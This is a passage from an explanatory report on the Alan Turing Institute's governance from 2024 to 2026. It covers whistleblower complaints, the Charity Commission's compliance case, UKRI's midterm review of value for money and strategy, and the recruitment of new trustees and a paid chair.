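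The institute replied that the Commission had not notified it of any complaint. It also said that an independent investigation of an earlier anonymous complaint to UKRI had raised no concerns. A parliamentary question dates the concerns to December 2024 and lists them as the transparency of the institute's finances, protection for staff who spoke out and the institute's duty of care.

UKRI passed this earlier complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team rather than investigating it itself, because it regarded the institute as a separate legal body responsible for its own staff complaints. In his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Vallance says that UKRI later received "the response to an independent review", but he does not name the reviewer or describe the evidence the reviewer considered.

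The investigation may well have been careful, but it was not fully independent, because the institute was responsible for arranging it. Under the institute's whistleblowing procedure, the board's audit and risk committee and members of the executive team discuss the outcome of such investigations, and staff had complained about the executives, among others. The procedure requires the institute to manage conflicts of interest and lets staff take a concern directly to the committee's chair. Still, a finding of no concerns would be more convincing if the institute had published the reviewer's name, remit and reasons.

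### The regulator's case

In August the Charity Commission was still deciding whether to act on the complaint. It stressed that it had reached no conclusions and had not opened a statutory inquiry, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. By 5 September it had opened a regulatory compliance case.

A compliance case is less serious than a statutory inquiry. The Charity Commission uses it to gather information and decide what action, if any, to take, as it explained in *Regulator critical of former trustees at Coventry City of Culture Trust*. The Commission may then close the case, advise the trustees or require improvements. A statutory inquiry is a formal investigation under the Charities Act 2011. It lets the Commission use its strongest powers, including suspending trustees, freezing a charity's property and appointing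 an interim manager to run the charity.

A compliance case can end in criticism, although opening one does not imply wrongdoing. According to *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale*, the Charity Commission gave Sentebale, a charity that works with young people in southern Africa, a formal plan to correct weaknesses in its governance and criticised all sides for conducting their dispute in public. Most compliance cases leave less of a public record, because the Commission publishes concluding statements on them only exceptionally, according to its *Case concluding statements*.

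The institute's trustees did not mention the case, which was still open, in the annual report that Gurr signed in December 2025. The Commission closed the case in March 2026 after giving the trustees formal advice, including on financial oversight and managing change.

The outcome did not clearly favour either side. The Commission saw reason to advise the trustees on their oversight of finances, although the institute had said that an earlier investigation raised no concerns on this and other subjects. The Commission and the earlier investigation may have looked at different periods or evidence. The advice on managing change also suggests that staff had a point about how the institute was carrying out its restructuring, even if the trustees were entitled to choose the strategy behind it. However, formal advice is not a finding that anyone misused public money, and the Commission did not use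 the powers that come with a statutory inquiry.

The Commission addressed its advice to the trustees, who had handed day-to-day decisions to the chief executive in 2024. Handing over these decisions made it more important for the trustees to scrutinise the executives regularly, but the 2024–25 report lists only two trustees on the audit and risk committee, which was responsible for finance, risk and whistleblowing.

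## A second funder review and a new board, April to December 2026

Doug Gurr left the institute on 1 April 2026, according to the higher education jobs site AcademicJobs. He went to chair the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, for five years, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. The government had made him interim chair in January 2025, so he held both posts for more than a year. When Peter Kyle wrote to him in July 2025 about the institute's priorities, Gurr was chairing both an independent charity and a public regulator whose chair ministers appoint. There is no sign that this affected his reply, but the CMA post took up some of his time during the redundancies and the charity regulator's case.

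Vanessa Lawrence, a trustee since 2020, became interim chair. She already led the committee that recruits new trustees. George Williamson, the permanent successor to Jean Innes as chief executive, started in May. The institute's main funder published its second review in the weeks between Gurr's departure and Williamson's arrival.

### The April verdict

The five-year, £100 million core grant came with a review at its halfway point, the end of September 2026, but UKRI reported about six months early. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* covered the findings on 2 April, the day after Gurr left.

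The headline was harsher than the review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the institute with strong foundations and "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but says that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". Strategic alignment here means how well the institute's work fits national needs as UKRI sees them.

UKRI called the review independent, but its announcement does not name the panel, describe its evidence or explain how it measured value for money. The 2023 panel named its members and interviewees, which made its reasoning easier to check.

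The review's first recommendation was a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". This went further than Gurr, who had told Kyle that defence should not be the sole focus. The trustees could adopt this mission as a strategy, provided the work still furthered education in the data sciences. They could change the charitable object itself only with the Charity Commission's consent and the support of most of the founding universities.

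UKRI had a lot of leverage because, on the published schedule, £63 million of the £100 million was still to come after March 2026. Charlotte Deane, the UKRI official responsible for AI, said it was prepared "to make difficult changes where they are needed in the national interest". UKRI intended to work with the incoming chief executive on a plan to carry out the recommendations, but the trustees were legally responsible for that plan, and they had no permanent chair.

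### What the reviewers wanted changed

The review called for "strengthened, transparent prioritisation and governance". Prioritisation means deciding which research to start, continue or stop. Staff had complained that the institute's recent project closures lacked transparency. UKRI did not define a transparent process, but it would presumably include published criteria and a record of who applied them. The board would also have to decide which closures needed its approval and which it could leave to the chief executive.

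The reviewers also wanted the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. By early 2024 it had suspended one scientific advisory group and disbanded another, and it has given little public explanation for either decision. The second group was disbanded a few months after UKRI's own auditors had recommended more outside advice, as a side effect of the constitutional reform that EPSRC had demanded.

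The remaining group, the Strategic Partners Board, was a poor substitute. It advises the executives and trustees on the research portfolio, but according to the Alan Turing Institute, the strategic partners include Accenture, Roche, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5. These organisations know what they need from research, and several pay for it. An independent scientist is better placed to tell the trustees that a well-funded project is weak. The institute did commission an outside review of one programme, digital society and policy, in 2024–25, but this did not amount to regular scrutiny.

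In the value-for-money framework, the institute and EPSRC would agree in advance what EPSRC expected for its grant and how both would measure it. The recommendation suggests that they had no adequate framework two years into the grant, although the 2023 panel had made performance measures a condition of funding. EPSRC shares the blame, since it decided whether the institute had met the conditions.

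The accounts show why the two sides needed to agree on a measure. In 2024–25 the institute and its trading company spent £9.2 million more than they received, and covered the gap from reserves. Legal fees rose from £183,000 to £658,000 and consultancy costs from £63,000 to £262,000. Judged only by that year's research, such spending looks like waste, but it may be good value if it makes the institute more effective. Outsiders also cannot assess defence work when the institute keeps the results secret.

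### Seats for stakeholders

The remaining recommendation was for stronger engagement with "key stakeholders, including representation on the board". UKRI did not say which stakeholders it meant or whether they should have a right to seats.

In 2026 EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, wanted outside interests to have more of a voice on the board. This appears to contradict the 2023 panel, which had objected to the founding universities' seats and vetoes. Times Higher Education quotes the panel's finding that the governance was "one of the barriers" to the institute's national role. EPSRC (2024) welcomed the panel's report as "fair and impartial".

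The two reviews may be compatible. The 2023 panel objected to the dominance of five universities and wanted a broader board. Adding a few people from defence, industry or other universities would fit that advice, provided that no group could control the board or block its decisions.

The conflict would arise if organisations gained a right to choose trustees. The Ministry of Defence, for example, is both a likely stakeholder and a partner of the institute. A seat reserved for the ministry would give a customer influence over its supplier, much as the old board gave influence to universities that received grants. It would also be hard to reconcile with the 2023 panel's call for independence from vested interests. The trustee in that seat would not represent the ministry in the ordinary sense, because a trustee's duty is to the charity.

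The existing rules allow a compromise. The Alan Turing Institute defines independent trustees as people who do not come from its members, the five universities and EPSRC, so they can have ties to government or business. The board could therefore appoint someone with a defence background as an independent trustee without changing the constitution, as long as it used an open process and managed any conflicts of interest. EPSRC could also fill the seat it has left empty since 2023. But every founder's nominee must be matched by an independent trustee, so broader representation could soon produce a large board.

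### A board running out of time

The board would have needed new members in 2026 even without the review. Trustees normally serve two terms of three years, and four had joined between April and August 2020. The table lists the nine trustees in December 2025, with dates and roles from the annual report and the Charity Commission's register.

| Trustee | Seat | Six years end | Committee role |
|---|---|---|---|
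| Doug Gurr | Independent, chair | Left April 2026 | None listed |
| Vanessa Lawrence | Independent | August 2026 | Chaired nominations and governance |
| Carina Namih | Independent | August 2026 | Chaired pay, equality and people |
| Hitesh Thakrar | Independent | August 2026 | Chaired audit and risk |
| Sally Radwan | Independent | June 2031 | None listed |
| Kerry Kirwan | Warwick | April 2026 | Audit and risk |
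| Geraint Rees | UCL | October 2029 | None listed |
| Jane Hillston | Edinburgh | November 2030 | Pay, equality and people |
| Anne Trefethen | Oxford | November 2030 | Nominations and governance |

Gurr's departure left four independents and four university nominees, which still met the rule on equal numbers. If the other four trustees had left when their six years ended, Radwan would have been the only independent, alongside three university nominees. All three committees would have lost their chairs, and the audit committee would have had no members. The board can extend a trustee's service when it needs to, and it probably did so for at least some of them.

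In its 2024–25 report, the institute had planned for vacancies in 2026 and asked whether the board needed a deputy chair. From 12 May to 11 June 2026, it advertised for at least two trustees. It sought accountants, people who had chaired audit or pay committees, senior personnel managers and people with experience as a deputy chair. Most of this experience matched the roles that Thakrar and Namih were due to give up.

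A second search for two trustees ran from 8 to 28 September. The Alan Turing Institute's *Appointment of Non-Executive Director and Member of the Board of Trustees (x2)* asks for senior experience in personnel management or in defence, security and national resilience. It no longer asks for finance or audit experience, perhaps because the first search had filled those gaps. Both searches asked for personnel experience, so the board probably still lacked it in September. That was a serious gap for an employer whose staff had twice protested in large numbers and whose regulator had advised it on managing change.

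The defence requirement brought the board closer to what UKRI and Kyle had asked for, though the advertisement was for individual expertise and did not offer any organisation a seat. In May, defence experience had only been desirable, alongside environmental research and private-sector AI. Neither search prioritised academic AI research. Most of the board's academic expertise came from the universities' nominees, so recruitment alone would not restore the scientific scrutiny the reviewers wanted.

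If both searches filled every place, they would add four independent trustees. Radwan and a new chair would bring the total to six, the same number the founders would have if all five universities and EPSRC used their seats. But the September search may have been a second attempt to fill the places advertised in May, in which case the board would be smaller.

It is not clear who joined the board in these rounds, or which of the 2020 trustees stayed on. Radwan, Rees, Hillston and Trefethen all had years left to serve, so they were probably still trustees in December 2026.

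### The search for a paid chair

The institute advertised for a permanent chair in July. The recruitment firm's notice, Perrett Laver's *Chair*, gives a deadline of 20 July, while The Alan Turing Institute gives 27 July, so the board probably extended the search by a week. The job takes about 30 days a year, with an initial term of three years. Candidates needed experience of leading boards and governing both companies and charities, and an understanding of why AI matters to defence and national security.

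The new chair must also hold security clearance or be willing to obtain it. This is reasonable for someone overseeing secret work, but it gives the state an indirect say in who is chosen, because the government decides who is cleared.

The board chooses its chair by a supermajority. On a board of eight, a threshold of either two-thirds or three-quarters would require six votes, so four university nominees voting together could block a candidate.

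Lawrence completed six years as a trustee on 1 August, five days after the later deadline. That was too soon for the board to interview candidates and appoint one, so it would have had to extend her service or ask someone else to fill in. No permanent appointment appears to have been announced by early December.

Charity trustees in England and Wales generally work unpaid, because the law bars them from profiting from their position without authority. A charity can pay someone for serving as a trustee only if its governing document allows it or the Charity Commission or a court gives permission. The Charities Act 2011 also lets charities pay trustees for certain other services, such as legal work. The trustee concerned must stay out of the decision, and the others must be satisfied that the payment is in the charity's interests.

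The institute had paid both earlier chairs. Gurr received £45,000 in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, 50% more than Howard Covington had. That would be £1,500 a day for 30 days' work a year. When the institute advertised for a new chair, it had not set the pay because it was still comparing rates elsewhere. The other trustees give about 20 days a year and receive only expenses. A difficult job may attract few good candidates if it is unpaid, but pay also gives the chair a personal reason to want to keep the post.

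### "Positive progress"

UKRI had asked for a plan by September 2026, with "critical success factors", the results that would show whether the plan was working. It said an independent assessment would follow.

On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money and that the institute was on the right trajectory. The magazine called the review a midterm review, the same term UKRI had used in April.

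The November findings most likely come from the promised assessment of the September plan, because they arrived about two months after the plan was due and address one of the two weaknesses UKRI had identified. But the shared name leaves some doubt about whether this was a new assessment or a later account of the April review. A new assessment would show improvement under Williamson, whereas a fuller account of the April review would mostly describe the period before he arrived.

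Even on the more favourable reading, a finding of progress is modest, because an institute can improve and still not offer satisfactory value for money. A finding about value for money also does not show whether the board has filled its gaps or restored outside scientific advice.

### Where the universities stand

In December 2025 the five founding universities were still members with the right to nominate trustees, though Cambridge's seat was vacant. Neither the April review nor the later recruitment notices proposed changing their membership or this right.

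The founders no longer appear to pay for their position. The 2024–25 accounts list income from research councils, companies and other partners, but no separate contribution from any university. That year the founders received £3.7 million in new grants from the institute, a quarter of the total, down from £4.3 million the year before.

The eight universities that joined in 2018 received almost as much in 2024–25, about £3.5 million after the institute reversed part of an earlier award to Birmingham. More than half went to Exeter, which received more than any founder. Newcastle is not listed separately, so any grant it received was below £100,000.

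These eight universities have no special constitutional status. They would gain a seat on the board only if the trustees chose one of their people as an independent trustee. The latest annual report does not mention their former advisory body, the University Partners Board. When Hillston became a trustee in 2024, the University of Edinburgh still listed all eight as having joined the institute in 2018.
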